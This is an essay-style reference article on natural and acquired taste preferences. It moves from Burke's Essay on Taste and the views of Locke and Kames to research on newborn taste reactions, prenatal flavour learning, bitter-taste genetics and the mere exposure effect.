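# Acquired and Natural Preferences, and What Stated Preferences Show About Value

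## Burke's distinction between natural and acquired taste

An acquired taste is a liking for something that a person at first found unpleasant or dull. Coffee, tobacco, strong spirits and chilli are the usual examples. A woman who spat out her first mouthful of coffee at twelve may drink three cups a day with pleasure at thirty. Coffee tastes much as it did, but something in her has changed. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have tried to work out what that is and whether it has any bearing on what is good for her.

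"She likes coffee" can mean several things. Her *preference* is her disposition to choose coffee over tea, or to rank it higher. Her *liking* is the pleasure the coffee gives her as she drinks it. Her *wanting* is the urge that gets her to the kettle in the morning, and it can grow while the liking falls. With a heavy cold, for example, she tastes almost nothing and still wants the cup. A preference she reports in a survey is a *stated preference*, and one that an economist infers from what she buys is a *revealed preference*. *Value* is what is good for her, and philosophers dispute whether that is anything more than what she prefers.

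The remaining two terms describe where a preference came from. A *natural preference* does not depend on habit, association or a drug effect. An *acquired preference* comes from exposure, learned association, drug effects or deliberate cultivation. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born writer who later sat in Parliament, gave an early and unusually clear account of the difference in his *Essay On Taste*, though he wrote of "relish" rather than "preference". He added the essay in 1759 to the second edition of his book on the sublime and the beautiful.

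### The argument of the essay

Burke wanted a theory of art that would explain what moves the imagination. He saw that this was hopeless if taste followed no fixed principles, since nobody can make rules for whims. He started with the palate because the faculty of taste takes its name from it, and perhaps also because this sense, which he called the most ambiguous of all, was the hardest case.

Burke argued that people's sense organs are built in nearly the same way, so things appear to them in nearly the same way, and what is sweet to one palate is sweet to another. He defended this without anatomical evidence, arguing that a sceptic who supposes that everyone perceives a different world undermines all reasoning, including the sceptic's own. He also held that the same cause, acting in the same manner on creatures of the same kind, has the same effect. An object must therefore give everyone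 whatever pleasure or pain it gives one person, provided that it acts "naturally, simply, and by its proper powers only". Burke said that everybody calls vinegar sour, honey sweet and aloes (a bitter plant juice) bitter, and that everybody finds the sweetness pleasant and the sourness and bitterness unpleasant. As evidence for this agreement about what is pleasant, he cited metaphors that everyone understands, such as a sour temper, a bitter fate and a sweet disposition.

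Burke's argument is weakest in its step from perception to pleasure. Two people can agree that a drink is bitter and disagree about whether it is nice. Metaphors such as "bitter curses" don't show which tastes people enjoy, because a man who orders a pint of bitter every evening also understands the phrase. His understanding is evidence of what English speakers associate with bitterness, but only weak evidence of what he likes to drink. Experiments on newborns give far more direct evidence than idiom does about whether sweetness pleases people before they have learned anything.

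The proviso about "proper powers" also risks making Burke's claim empty. If he can attribute every disagreement to some outside influence, no disagreement could count against him. He needs an independent way of telling when habit has interfered.

Burke did have an account of how habit interferes with natural taste. He observed that people see whatever is in front of them, but they put things in their mouths for a purpose, as food or medicine, and the later effects of those things gradually form the palate. In his examples, Turks enjoy opium for its agreeable delirium, the Dutch enjoy tobacco for its pleasant stupor, and the common people of his own country drink spirits because spirits banish care. He thought nobody would have bothered with any of these for the taste alone. In his view, the effect leads people to use the drug often, and frequent use combined with the pleasant effect has then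 "made the taste itself at last agreeable".

Burke added that all of these, along with tea and coffee, passed from the apothecary's shop to the table, and that people took them for health long before they thought of them as pleasures. He gave no dates or records for this history, but the mechanism does not depend on it. A student who starts drinking coffee to stay awake before an exam goes through the same sequence. A more serious gap is that Burke never asked whether the repetition or the agreeable effect would be enough alone. Only modern experiments on drug effects began to separate the two.

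### Can people tell which of their tastes they acquired?

Burke used the person's own knowledge as an independent check. He claimed that people keep the ability to tell an acquired relish from a natural one "to the very last", and he gave three cases in support.

According to Burke, a man who has come to prefer tobacco to sugar still knows that tobacco is not sweet, and knows that habit alone reconciled him to it. If he said that tobacco tasted like sugar, or that he couldn't tell milk from vinegar, we would conclude that his organs were out of order. We would no more discuss flavours with him than discuss arithmetic with someone who denied that the parts add up to the whole. Burke's argument is persuasive about perception, since habit can turn a dislike into a liking without changing the perceived quality. But Burke also assumes that the man knows why he likes tobacco. The man can find out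 that tobacco is bitter by tasting it now, but he can't find out by tasting that habit made it pleasant, because that is a fact about his past.

Burke next argues that you would hardly describe an unknown fruit as sweet and pleasant like tobacco, opium or garlic, even to people who use those things constantly and enjoy them. That is true, but the phrase is awkward because tobacco isn't sweet, regardless of how people came to enjoy it. The comparison stops sounding odd without the word "sweet". Wine merchants, for example, now praise a red for its notes of tobacco.

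The opium user is the best of the three examples because Burke uses it to make a prediction. He imagines a man who has come to enjoy the taste of opium more than that of butter or honey. Burke has hardly any doubt that this man, if offered a bolus (a large pill) of squills, a nauseous bitter drug he isn't used to, would take the butter or honey instead. On this view, habit has changed the man's palate at one point and left the rest of it like everyone else's. Burke also claims that the man will react to any new taste as people naturally do, even if it resembles the one he has learned to like.

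Burke's contemporary Henry Home, Lord Kames, disagreed. Kames was a Scottish judge and philosopher whose *Elements of Criticism* (1762) includes a chapter on custom and habit. He held that once habit has made the taste of any one food agreeable, we like that taste wherever we find it, so that a man who has run out of tobacco will make do with any bitter herb.

The two examples clash less than they seem to. Burke's man chooses between squills and honey, while Kames's man chooses between a bitter herb and nothing. Kames's man is also craving a smoke, so he may take the herb more from wanting it than from liking it. Burke and Kames do contradict each other about similar tastes, but the choice of honey over squills cannot settle the disagreement, because an opium user could find squills much less nasty than other people do and still choose honey. A better test would be to give squills to regular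 opium users and to people who had never taken opium, when nobody needed a dose, and compare how unpleasant each group found them. Neither Burke nor Kames reported trying such a test.

A harder objection to Burke's claim about self-knowledge was in print decades before he wrote. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke described a grown man who made himself ill by eating honey. Afterwards even the word "honey" makes him feel sick, and he knows exactly when the aversion began. Locke pointed out that if this had happened to him as a small child, the aversion would be just as strong, but he would have forgotten the cause and everyone would consider the dislike natural. Locke thought that a large part of the aversions people call natural have forgotten causes like this, though he allowed that some are truly inborn.

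Locke's example is about a dislike, but the same thing can happen with a liking. Burke's cases make it look easy to know which of one's own tastes are acquired, because they are mostly drugs that people take up late enough to remember the first nasty mouthful. Someone raised on chilli or pickled fish from infancy has no such memory. Burke could retreat to a weaker claim, which some of his wording suggests, that everyone remembers sweetness well enough to use it as a standard for other tastes. That may be true, but it would not help the person in Locke's example who hates honey, because that person's sense of the standard is what went wrong, and introspection cannot reveal this.

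### Three meanings of "natural"

Burke used "natural" in three senses and moved between them without saying so. Sometimes he meant that a pleasure is *unlearned*, as when he wrote of the original causes of pleasure. Sometimes he meant that it is *shared*, the same in "high and low, learned and unlearned". And sometimes he meant that *the thing's own qualities* cause it, as in his phrase about proper powers. He seems to have assumed that any pleasure natural in one sense would be natural in the others.

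The three meanings of "natural" don't always apply together. A baby born with an unusual palate might detest honey from the first spoonful, and her dislike would be unlearned but not shared. If every mother in a village weans her children on the same sour milk, all the adults may love it, but they will all have learned to. Opium is the most awkward example because it is Burke's own. The drug's powers cause its delirium as well as its bitterness, and a user needs no training to feel that delirium on the first dose. The pleasure of being drugged is therefore natural by two of the three meanings, and the user has acquired only his enjoyment of the taste.

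Burke could reply that he was speaking of a thing's qualities as tasted. But then his benchmarks, milk, butter and honey, are open to doubt. He said that foods form the palate through their nourishing effects, just as medicines do through theirs, and people have usually eaten these three foods since childhood. By his own mechanism, some of the pleasure in butter may therefore be acquired, and calling it natural doesn't settle how much. A defender of Burke would still be right that association can't explain every pleasure, since something has to please or hurt to begin with before anything else can become pleasant by being linked to it. So there must be some natural likings, but it doesn't follow that the ones on Burke's list are among them.

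None of the three meanings includes the idea that a natural pleasure is better for the person who has it. Burke's vocabulary suggests this, since he called the opium user's palate "vitiated" and the smoker's pleasures "alien". But his argument is about agreement between people. It gives no reason to think that the smoker enjoys his pipe less than a child enjoys sugar, or that he would be better off without the enjoyment (as opposed to without the smoke).

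The argument does support a rule about evidence. Burke held that we can dispute about what is naturally pleasing, because what naturally pleases one person will please others. He conceded that this fails for a "peculiar or acquired relish", where we have to draw our conclusions from the habits, prejudices and illnesses of the particular man. A stranger can therefore infer very little from the coffee drinker's enjoyment about whether he would enjoy his first cup, unless he knows how she came to like coffee. The concession is easy to miss in the essay, but it has held up better than the claim about self-knowledge.

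Burke thought some changes of taste come from knowledge rather than habit. A man who has never seen a sculpture is delighted by a barber's block, the wooden head for displaying wigs, because it looks like a person. Later he sees better work and despises the block. Burke denied that the man's taste had changed. The man enjoyed the likeness both times, but had since learned to notice more. Experience can therefore change what someone enjoys either by changing the liking directly, as with tobacco, or by showing him something he had missed. Burke did not claim that learning to notice more makes a person happier. He despaired of ever getting as much pleasure from the greatest works as he had felt when young from pieces he now thought trifling.

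### Locke and Kames on custom

Locke had argued before Burke that use makes things pleasant, and he also used tobacco as an example. In a chapter of the *Essay* on the will, he wrote that people may neglect bread or tobacco that would be good for their health because they have no relish for it. Reason gets them to try it, and "use finds, or custom makes them pleasant". Locke distinguished this from the way the thought of getting well can make a nasty potion easier to swallow. In that case the pleasure belongs to the prospect of health, whereas repetition can make the act itself pleasant. The tobacco example also shows that a taste can outlast the reason for acquiring it. No doctor now prescribes tobacco, and the belief that it was good for health was false, but people who took it up for that reason came to enjoy their pipes anyway.

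Unlike Burke, whose conclusion was theoretical, Locke drew a practical one. He wrote that men "may and should correct their palates", because fashion and bad education have corrupted their tastes, and contrary habits can teach them to enjoy what actually makes them happy. He was thinking mainly of virtue. On this view, whether a pleasure leads to happiness matters far more than whether it is natural or acquired.

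Locke also did not believe in a common standard of taste. He wrote that you could no more delight everyone with riches or glory than satisfy everyone's hunger with cheese or lobsters, which some people find delicious and others nauseating. In his view, whether a food tastes pleasant depends on how well it suits a particular palate, and palates vary greatly. Burke would presumably answer that custom has shaped people's taste for foods like cheese and lobster, and that people agree about plain sweetness. That may be right, but it needs evidence about which likings come before custom, which neither man had.

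Kames followed the process for longer than either of them. His examples of things we dislike at first but grow fond of through custom were coffee, tobacco and asafoetida (a foul-smelling resin). He was less helpful on why anyone persists past the early disgust, which Burke's drug effect explains rather well for tobacco and coffee. But Kames also had cases that involved no drug. He knew a man who, after giving up the sea, built a mound shaped like a quarter-deck in his garden and took his walks there. Burke's sequence can't account for that man, unless the walking itself counts as the agreeable effect. Kames admitted that he had tried to find out how custom works on us and had failed.

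Kames's description of tobacco is the most detailed of the three. Disgust fades until the taste is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and then relish appears and grows to a peak. Burke's account ends there, with the taste agreeable. In Kames's account, the relish then declines while the habit keeps strengthening. So does what he called the pain of want, an uneasiness that at first has no particular object and later becomes a desire for tobacco. Eventually people smoke without noticing. The remaining pleasure comes mostly from ending the pain, and Kames compared it to being let off the rack.

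Kames thought that nobody forms a habit of honey as they do of tobacco, because intense pleasures cloy before a habit can take hold. If he was right, how strongly people are attached to something is a poor guide to how much they enjoy it. Smokers often said they would sooner go without food or sleep than without tobacco. Kames believed them, but he put this down to the greater pain of going without tobacco, and warned against concluding that it gave them as much delight as a meal.

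## What people like before they have learned anything

Burke's evidence that everyone starts out with the same likings came from adults, who have had decades of custom. Newborns have had almost none, but they can't say what they like, so researchers watch their faces, time their sucking and measure how much they swallow.

### Newborns and the basic tastes

In the 1970s Jacob Steiner, who worked in Jerusalem, put flavoured solutions into the mouths of newborns and recorded their expressions. Bitter solutions made the babies lower the corners of their mouths and raise their upper lips, while sugar made them relax and suck. However, an observer who knows what a baby has just tasted may see the grimace he expects.

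A later experiment, *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities*, addressed that worry. The researchers filmed 23 newborns tasting plain water, two strengths of sugar solution (the stronger about three times as sugary as cola), two strengths of urea, and quinine, the bitter compound in tonic water. The scorers did not know what each baby had tasted. Some facial movements occurred with every liquid, including water. Others consistently accompanied one taste, and stronger solutions produced more of them.

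In *Differential Facial Responses to Four Basic Tastes in Newborns*, Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster (1988) scored the individual facial muscle movements of 12 babies about two hours old. The babies distinguished sweet from the other tastes. They also distinguished sour from bitter, pursing their lips at sour and gaping at bitter.

It is less clear that these faces show liking. Steiner saw much the same expressions in babies born without most of the forebrain, so a baby may be able to make them without enjoying anything. Babies also suck more eagerly for sugar water and drink more of it, which is evidence that they prefer it. It is reasonable to guess that they enjoy it too.

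Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain the babies' reactions. Unfamiliar things can put babies off, and quinine is new to a newborn, but so is a very strong sugar solution, which they take happily. It is also hard to see how a baby two hours old could have learned to dislike bitterness, since nothing bitter has ever made it ill.

Burke claimed that everyone finds sourness unpleasant, as they do bitterness, but the evidence on sourness is mixed. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* lists sour among the tastes infants reject, while *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* describes newborns as neutral or even positive about it, depending on the strength. *The Influence of Taste Liking* may explain the disagreement. Newborns pull a face at sour solutions, but when researchers added citric acid to water, infants drank about as much of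 it as they did of plain water. By a year and a half, between a fifth and a third of children prefer a sugar solution with a lot of acid in it. They have been eating fruit by then, so nobody can say how much of this preference is learned, but it contradicts Burke's claim that everyone dislikes sourness.

According to *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking*, babies one to four days old look indifferent to water with 4.3 grams of salt in 100 millilitres, which is saltier than the sea. They may be unable to taste it, since animal studies suggest that the mechanisms for detecting salt mature after birth. However, one study found that newborns sucked in fewer bursts when the water was only mildly salty, so they may notice the salt. In the 1980s Gary Beauchamp and colleagues found that at around four months, babies begin to drink lightly salted water more readily than plain water.

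A liking that appears at four months need not be learned. It could develop as the baby matures, just as teeth do later. But a four-month-old has also had hundreds of feeds from which she could have learned it, and watching her drink salted water won't show which explanation is right.

### Learning before birth

Some of what a baby likes at birth is already learned. Flavours from the mother's food reach the amniotic fluid, which the fetus swallows and inhales, and it probably detects them mostly by smell rather than taste. Benoist Schaal and colleagues (2000) found that newborns whose mothers had eaten anise-flavoured sweets in the last two weeks of pregnancy preferred the smell of anise, while other newborns did not. The researchers tested some of the babies only hours after birth, when they had hardly fed.

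Women who like anise might differ from other women in ways that affect their babies, so it helps to assign the diet at random. Julie Mennella and colleagues (2001) did that with carrot juice. Some mothers drank it during the last three months of pregnancy, some while breastfeeding, and some drank only water. At about five and a half months, the babies tried cereal made with carrot juice. *Communicating hunger and satiation in the first 2 years of life*, which reviews the trial, reports that babies exposed to carrot before birth or through breast milk made fewer negative faces at the cereal.

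Mothers in the carrot groups also rated their babies as enjoying it more, but they knew what they had been drinking. The babies exposed in the womb ate somewhat more of it, but *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* gives a p-value of 0.34 for that difference, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about a third of the time. The trial is decent evidence that early exposure reduces grimacing, but weak evidence that it makes babies eat more. *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017) reports that babies' facial expressions and how much they eat change together in only some experiments.

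A group based at Durham University has tried to film the reaction before birth. For *Flavor Sensing in Utero and Emerging Discriminative Behaviors in the Human Fetus* (2022), Ustun, Reissland and colleagues gave pregnant women a single capsule of powdered carrot or kale, waited about twenty minutes, and scanned them with ultrasound at 32 and 36 weeks. They compared 35 fetuses in the carrot group and 34 in the kale group with archived scans of 30 whose mothers had taken nothing. Coders who didn't know which group a scan came from counted facial movements frame by frame. At 32 weeks, the kale group made what the team called a cry-face 0.71 times a minute, against 0.24 for the comparison group and 0.18 for the carrot group. The kale group made laughter-faces 0.05 times a minute, against 0.19 for the comparison group and 0.48 for the carrot group.

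Schaal, Ustun and colleagues (2023) told a critic in *(As yet) unsolved questions about amniotic fluid-borne flavours and their perception* that they had given these faces emotional names for convenience, and that nobody can yet infer what a fetus feels. They had not preregistered the analysis of the scans, and nobody measured how much carrot or kale reached the amniotic fluid.

The fetuses may also not have had Burke's untouched palate. Mothers in both groups reported eating carrots more often than kale, so the fetuses had probably been exposed to carrot more often before the experiment began. The team found no link between the mothers' vegetable eating and the fetuses' movements, but with so few fetuses they could easily have missed a modest one.

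The follow-ups are more informative about learning. After the second scan, some of the mothers kept taking their capsules at least four times a week for three weeks. *Flavor learning and memory in utero as assessed through the changing pattern* (Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues, 2025) reports how 32 of the babies, at about three weeks old, reacted to swabs of carrot and kale powder held under their noses. Babies from the kale group made 0.19 cry-faces a minute when smelling kale and 0.94 when smelling carrot. Babies from the carrot group made 1.32 a minute for kale and practically none for carrot.

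So the babies grimaced at different vegetables depending on what their mothers had swallowed. Every mother took capsules, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from ordinary development. The babies also only smelled the kale, and bitterness is a taste, so the experiment doesn't show whether three weeks of capsules affected the dislike of bitterness itself.

Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, tested 12 of the children again at about three years old. In their statistical model, kale drew about three times as many cry-faces as carrot, and repeated exposure to the flavour before birth cut the number to about a third. Familiar kale would therefore draw about as many cry-faces as unfamiliar carrot. The effect of familiarity on smiles was not statistically significant.

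The model behind this result pools all four ages, and only 24 of its 147 observations are of three-year-olds. The very small p-value (below 0.001) is therefore weak evidence that the memory lasts three years. Reissland and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have kept eating the vegetable in between. Parents probably serve carrots more often to children who don't grimace at them.

Ustun, Covey and Reissland, three members of the Durham group, had earlier reviewed the wider literature in *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans* (2023). They concluded that responses to flavour carry over from the womb into the first year, although the mother's diet did not affect every kind of reaction consistently. It seems fairly safe to say that babies learn some smells before birth, but how long the learning lasts is much less certain.

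### People who can't taste the bitterness

Some differences between babies come from their mothers' diets, but others are inherited, which Burke's premise of near-identical organs did not allow for. In 1932 Arthur Fox reported that some people, himself included, could barely detect a compound called phenylthiocarbamide (PTC), which others found very bitter. Researchers gave people paper strips soaked in PTC, asked what they tasted, and soon found that the ability to taste it is inherited in nearly the simple pattern Mendel had described in peas.

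The difference lies mostly in TAS2R38, the gene for one of about 25 bitter receptors on the tongue. It has two common versions, PAV and AVI, named after the amino acids at the three places where their proteins differ. The PAV receptor responds to PTC and to a related thyroid drug, propylthiouracil (PROP), but the AVI receptor doesn't. Everyone inherits two copies of the gene, and people with two AVI copies usually taste little or nothing of either chemical.

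Non-tasters are too common to be dismissed as a few defective cases. Boxer and Garneau (2015), in *Rare haplotypes of the gene TAS2R38 confer bitter taste sensitivity in humans*, found that AVI made up 53.1 per cent of the copies of the gene in their sample and PAV 42.3 per cent. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, about 28 per cent of them (0.531 × 0.531) will have two copies of AVI. That is close to the worldwide figure of about 25 per cent non-tasters in *A Population-Based Approach to Study the Impact of PROP Perception*. The share of AVI copies ranges from zero in some groups to two thirds in others, according to *Taste Receptors Mediate Sinonasal Immunity and Respiratory Disease*.

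*Perceived Bitterness of Antidesma bunius Berries Is Inversely Related to hTAS2R38-PAV Diplotype* reports that some people who can't taste PTC find the berries of this South-East Asian tree bitter, while people with two copies of PAV, the most reliable tasters of PTC, never do. Each group can therefore miss a bitterness that people in the other group taste. This makes it hard to maintain, as Burke might have, that non-tasters merely lack something, as colour-blind people do, and that the tasters' palate is still the human standard.

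Even aloes, one of Burke's own examples, is a poor choice. Alexey Pronin and colleagues found in *Specific Alleles of Bitter Receptor Genes Influence Human Sensitivity to the Bitterness of Aloin and Saccharin* (2007) that people inherit different sensitivities to aloin, the main bitter compound in aloes. Burke is probably still right that everyone calls a high enough dose bitter, but two healthy people can disagree about a low dose and both be reporting accurately.

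None of this means that a single gene explains what people like. In *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil*, 243 people rated the bitterness of PROP at five strengths. Their versions of TAS2R38 explained about 29 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and a second receptor gene, TAS2R4, explained another 7 to 8 per cent. Most of the variation remained unexplained, even though PROP was chosen because TAS2R38 has such a strong effect on how bitter it tastes. TAS2R38 does sometimes affect liking. According to *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences*, people with two copies of PAV like rocket less than people with two copies of AVI.

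### What is left of Burke's premise

Burke's argument fails as he stated it because people's organs of taste differ. A weaker version is still true: nearly all babies accept sweetness and reject strong bitterness before anyone could plausibly have taught them to. Genes affect how bitter a given substance tastes to each person, and by the day of birth, what the mother ate during pregnancy has already begun to shape how the baby responds to smells.

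This evidence best supports the first of Burke's three meanings of "natural", that a pleasure is unlearned, and mainly for sweetness. It supports the meaning "shared" only as a tendency with many exceptions. It counts against the idea that the pleasure comes only from the thing's own qualities, because the same berry tastes bitter to some people but not to others.

A liking present at birth is also weaker evidence of an unlearned preference than Burke or Locke would have supposed. Locke worried about children who learn an aversion and forget how they learned it. The babies in the anise study learned their preference before birth, and they won't remember learning it when they grow up.

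## What repeated exposure does by itself

Burke did not settle whether repetition alone would have made his smoker like smoking. To test this, researchers must repeatedly present people with something that does them neither good nor harm and see whether they come to like it. Psychologists call this increase in liking the *mere exposure effect*. The effect is modest, and too much exposure can reverse it.

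### Zajonc's nonsense words

The best-known experiments are by the social psychologist Robert Zajonc. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), he taught 72 people to pronounce nonsense words that he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good), what each one meant. Words that people had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. He rotated the words so that one person's rare word was another person's common one, and all twelve got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often.

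Saying a word 25 times also makes it easier to say, and people may have been responding to that. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-looking characters, which people only looked at, and the ratings rose from 2.67 to 3.78. Ratings of men's yearbook photographs rose from 2.79 to 3.61, although three of the twelve faces didn't show the effect.

A gain of about one point on a seven-point scale is large for less than a minute of exposure. But Zajonc asked about liking only in the experiment with photographs, and even then he asked how much people might like a man they had never met. Guessing that a character means something nice is different from enjoying it, though Zajonc thought a direct question would probably have given the same result.

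He also found that ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from one showing to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. Most of the gain comes early, so ten more encounters with a familiar English word should make no measurable difference to how people rate it.

Zajonc also had evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is much weaker. Across seven vegetables, the rank correlation between the tonnage that American farms produced and how much high-school students liked them was 0.96. He admitted that popularity could drive production instead, since farmers have good reason to grow what people like.

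### The size and shape of the effect

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. The square of that correlation is about 0.07, which means exposure accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings.

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall with repeated exposure, at least for things people look at. Sounds did not show the same curve. The simplest formula for such a curve gives liking after *n* exposures as *a* + *bn* − *cn*², where *b* and *c* are positive. Each exposure adds less than the one before, and liking peaks at *n* = *b*/(2*c*).

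A negative squared term does not by itself prove that liking falls, because a curve that rises and then flattens also produces one. However, separate evidence shows that liking can drop. *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news coverage, notes that about ten presentations reliably raise liking, but thirty or more can lower it for some kinds of material.

Some experiments find no effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one in which younger and older adults saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and then rated 48. The researchers used methods that had produced the effect before, but participants did not prefer the faces they had seen most often. The statistical analysis gave more support to there being no effect than to the test having missed one.

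### Why contact alone might please

Zajonc thought repeated exposure increases liking by reducing fear. An animal is safer if it is wary of new things, and it becomes less wary each time it meets one without harm. He cited a young raven that would stare at an unfamiliar bottle from a high perch for hours before coming near it. He also measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises with arousal, while they looked at his nonsense words. New words produced a strong response, which shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings.

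But a smaller skin response might only mean that people were less surprised. A made-up adjective is unlikely to have frightened anyone very much, and scores in the rating experiments seem to have kept rising well after the eighth showing.

*Learned safety* is a narrower idea about food. Someone eats a strange vegetable, isn't ill afterwards, and treats it as safe from then on. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure, Sensory Learning*, a review, credits repeated tasting with working partly in this way. It is a sensible explanation for vegetables, but it can't explain Zajonc's results, since nobody expects an adjective to poison them. (Learning that a food does the body good is a different process from learning that it does no harm.)

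Many psychologists prefer an explanation based on *fluency*, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A familiar character takes less effort to process, that ease is pleasant, and some of the pleasure attaches to the character. In one version of the theory, people mistake the ease for a sign that they like the thing, so the effect should be strongest when they don't realise they have seen it before. But *Exposure Is Not Enough*, which kept exposure times equal, found an effect only for images people were aware of. This counts against the idea that people mistake ease for liking, but not against the simpler version of the theory.

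None of these explanations accounts for the later fall in liking. Once fear has gone, it can't decrease further, and repeated viewing doesn't make a character harder to read. A popular solution adds boredom as a second process. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor model of this kind, in which people first enjoy learning that a thing is harmless and then tire of it. Montoya and colleagues concluded that the existing models did not fit their results adequately.

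Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that researchers should count how often something appears relative to its competitors, because the most common item stands out. In earlier experiments, Chinese characters that people saw nine times had an average rating of 0.77, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the other characters appeared three times, and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. Those figures come from separate experiments, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran a new one that varied relative and absolute frequency independently. Higher relative frequency raised liking, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect.

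This would explain a result of Bornstein's that is hard to account for with the other theories. He found a moderate effect when people saw many items mixed together, but no significant effect when they saw a single item over and over. On this view, hearing one song on a loop may do little to make someone like it, while hearing it more often than the other songs on the radio would do more.

### Juice, cheese and daikon

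In an experiment much like Zajonc's, the psychologist Patricia Pliner (1982) had 24 adults taste unfamiliar fruit juices twenty times, ten times, five times or not at all. *An effective procedure for changing food preferences in 5-7-year-old children* (Horne, Lowe and colleagues, 1995) reports that people's stated preference for a juice rose with the number of tastings, but that the effect faded within days. Most people's taste for coffee lasts much longer, so either they maintain it by drinking more coffee or something besides exposure contributes to it.

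Leann Birch and Diane Marlin (1982) tried the same thing with two- and three-year-olds. In one study they gave the children five new cheeses between two and twenty times each, and in a second study they gave them five new fruits up to twenty times. When the children chose between two of the foods, they preferred the one they had tasted more often.

The children do seem to need to taste the food. In a later experiment by Birch and colleagues, children either tasted a food or just looked at it for ten seconds, close enough to smell it. Looking improved their opinion of how the food looked but not of how it tasted, while tasting improved both. A parent who keeps serving celery may therefore achieve very little if the child never tastes it. Horne and colleagues filmed a child who left six unwanted foods, including celery, untouched evening after evening until the researchers introduced cartoonish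 heroes and prizes.

*Eating Veggies Is Fun!* describes *Tiny Tastes*, a randomised trial in which children aged four to six ranked six vegetables. Children in the tasting group then tried a small piece of their fourth choice, which they mildly disliked, twelve times over three weeks. Their liking for it rose more than it did among children who had no tastings, and the gain was still there three months later. This is better evidence than Pliner's that tasting can have lasting effects, although children who come to accept a vegetable may also eat more of it at home.

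The results with daikon, a large white radish, are harder to interpret. Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, gave it to Danish kindergarten children seven times, either twice a week, once a week or once a fortnight. Liking and intake rose in all three groups, and intake levelled off at the fourth serving. But both also rose in the control group, which tasted daikon only at the test sessions. The researchers concluded that even a few tastings are enough. Liking and intake may also have risen because the children were six months older by the end and more used to being tested by strangers.

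*Effectiveness of a kindergarten-based intervention to increase vegetable intake* cites a meta-analysis that recommends eight to ten tastings for children aged two to five, and several trials in which three to five were enough. These figures are based on how much children eat, which can change even if their enjoyment does not. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes an American preschool programme that served unfamiliar fruit and vegetables twice a week for eight months. Compared with children at another centre, those in the programme had 3.5 times the odds of being willing to try turnip, 3.9 times for swede and 2.4 times for beetroot. Willingness to try the other six foods did not change significantly, and the children did not like any of the vegetables more than the comparison group did.

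### When more contact lowers liking

Eating the same food repeatedly can make it less pleasant. Much of this decline happens within a single meal and has little to do with being full. In *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982) gave 24 schoolchildren as many Smarties of their favourite colour as they wanted. Smarties are sugar-coated chocolates, and the four colours in the experiment tasted identical. On a 100-millimetre scale, pleasantness ratings fell by 45 millimetres for the colour the children had been eating and by 33 for the colours they had only tasted. When the team repeated the experiment with younger boys, the ratings fell by 44 and 25 millimetres.

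The researchers called this *sensory-specific satiety*, meaning that the food someone has just eaten loses more of its pleasantness than other foods do. It affects how much people eat as well as how pleasant they say the food is. Students ate 14 per cent more pasta when it came in three shapes than when they had only their favourite shape, and 15 per cent more cream cheese sandwiches when the flavour changed between courses. Changing the colour of the Smarties did not make people eat more.

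Satiety of this kind wears off between meals, but liking for a food can also decline more slowly over days. In *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake*, Hetherington, Bell and Rolls (2000) had 21 volunteers eat either chocolate or french fries every day for fifteen days. The volunteers who ate chocolate found it less pleasant, ranked it lower, and snacked on it less often outside the laboratory, while the fries kept their ranking.

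This fits Kames's view that intense pleasures cloy. But the experiment used only one sweet food and one salty one, so it can't show that sweetness made the difference. When the volunteers could eat as much as they wanted in the laboratory, they ate as much chocolate as before, though they enjoyed it less.

Averages like these also hide people whose tastes move in opposite directions. Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food*, had 45 men taste several drinks a day for six days, and sorted the 316 combinations of man and drink into five patterns by how the ratings moved. In 130 combinations the rating barely changed, because the man either loved or hated the drink throughout. In 150 it fell by about a tenth of a point a day on a seven-point scale, and in only 36 did it rise, by about a third of a point a day.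 Sorting ratings this way will always find some that rise and some that fall, even in noise, so it is reassuring that the team found the same five patterns in an independent set of data on snacks.

### What decides the direction

The effect of repeated exposure seems to depend a good deal on how much people like a thing at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had 40 people sniff the same pens in six sessions at least a day apart. Lilac and shampoo became more pleasant. Strawberry, which people had liked most at the start, did not change, and neither did the smells of cheese and faeces. The pleasantness rating of an unscented pen rose most, by 111 points on a 600-point scale. People also rated that pen as smelling stronger by the end, so part of the change may have been in how they used the scales. The general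 pattern held when the researchers left the unscented pen out.

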